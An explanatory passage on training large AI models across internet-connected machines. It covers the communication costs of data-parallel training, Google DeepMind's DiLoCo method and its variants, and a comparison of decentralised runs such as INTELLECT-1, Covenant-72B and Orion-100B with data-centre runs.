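Builders could also combine many small computers over the internet. There is plenty of hardware in principle, but the connections are slow. In ordinary data-parallel training, each machine holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the machines have to average their corrections, and there is one correction for each parameter. Each exchange takes

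2 × parameters × bits per correction ÷ connection speed

with the 2 covering both sending and receiving. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applied this to DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters. With 32-bit corrections and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange takes about 8 days. Training took about 235,000 steps, so communication alone would last more than 5,000 years.

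Researchers at Google DeepMind designed DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, to make these exchanges rarer:

1. Every group of machines receives the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy separately for up to several hundred steps.
3. The groups average the changes they have made since the last exchange.
4. A second optimiser uses this average to update the shared model, and the groups start again from the result.

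If the machines exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the communication time in the DeepSeek example falls from 5,000 years to about ten. Sending 4 bits per correction instead of 32 cuts that to a little over a year. Newer versions of the method send part of the update while the machines keep calculating.

Synchronising less often produces a worse model for the same amount of calculation, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. The original DiLoCo tests showed only a small loss of quality with 500 steps between exchanges, but *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a larger one in tests with slow connections. Eight workers on 100-megabit lines spent 36% of their time calculating when they synchronised every 100 steps and 85% when they synchronised every 1,000. The longer interval also raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from 18.7 to 28.2.

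More participants also make DiLoCo less efficient. Going from one group to eight costs as much performance as cutting the training compute 1.5-fold. If that pattern holds, N groups need

1.5^(log₈ N)

times as much compute as one data centre, or about six times as much for 10,000 groups. Nobody has tested it at that scale.

The largest training runs over the internet are still far from the frontier. The table's figures for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B come from the formula for training compute.

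| Run | Connection | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | internet | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Marin 535B | data centre | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 | data centre | not public | not public | 5 × 10²⁶ |

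Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developers stopped training it after two days to save money, so it demonstrates a method and is not a finished model.

The two projects also differ in who can join. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Orion divided the model itself among 16 machines, each with one older A100 chip, at $1.25 an hour per machine. The machines had to exchange intermediate results constantly, so the developers compressed the results 64-fold, and training ran at about 65% of the speed of a data centre. Orion makes it cheaper to take part but not to train a model, because eight B200s cost 2.5 times as much as a full set of 16 machines, at $20 an hour, but can do more than three times as much calculation.

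Decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates they would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough hardware this decade. At its peak, the protein simulator Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, 4% of Grok 4's compute. The equipment behind Bitcoin, worth about $30 billion, suggests that such networks could grow much larger, but Bitcoin pays its participants directly.

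Large companies can use the same methods on far better hardware. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version that Google DeepMind developed for training across distant data centres. In a comparison with eight sites, it reduced the connection speed needed between them from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. Companies that can't get 10 gigawatts of power in one place could use such methods to split a training run across ten smaller sites. DiLoCo may therefore help the largest developers grow as much as it helps small ones take part.

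Scattered machines are better suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the best. Most of the work is writing answers, which each machine can do alone. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train its INTELLECT-2 model. The machines still need regular copies of the model as it improves, and these can be slow to download. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports that a 9-gigabyte copy takes about ten minutes over a typical home connection, by which time the next version is ready. Pluralis therefore sends only the changes to the model to the Macs, which write the answers, while a single data-centre chip does the training.
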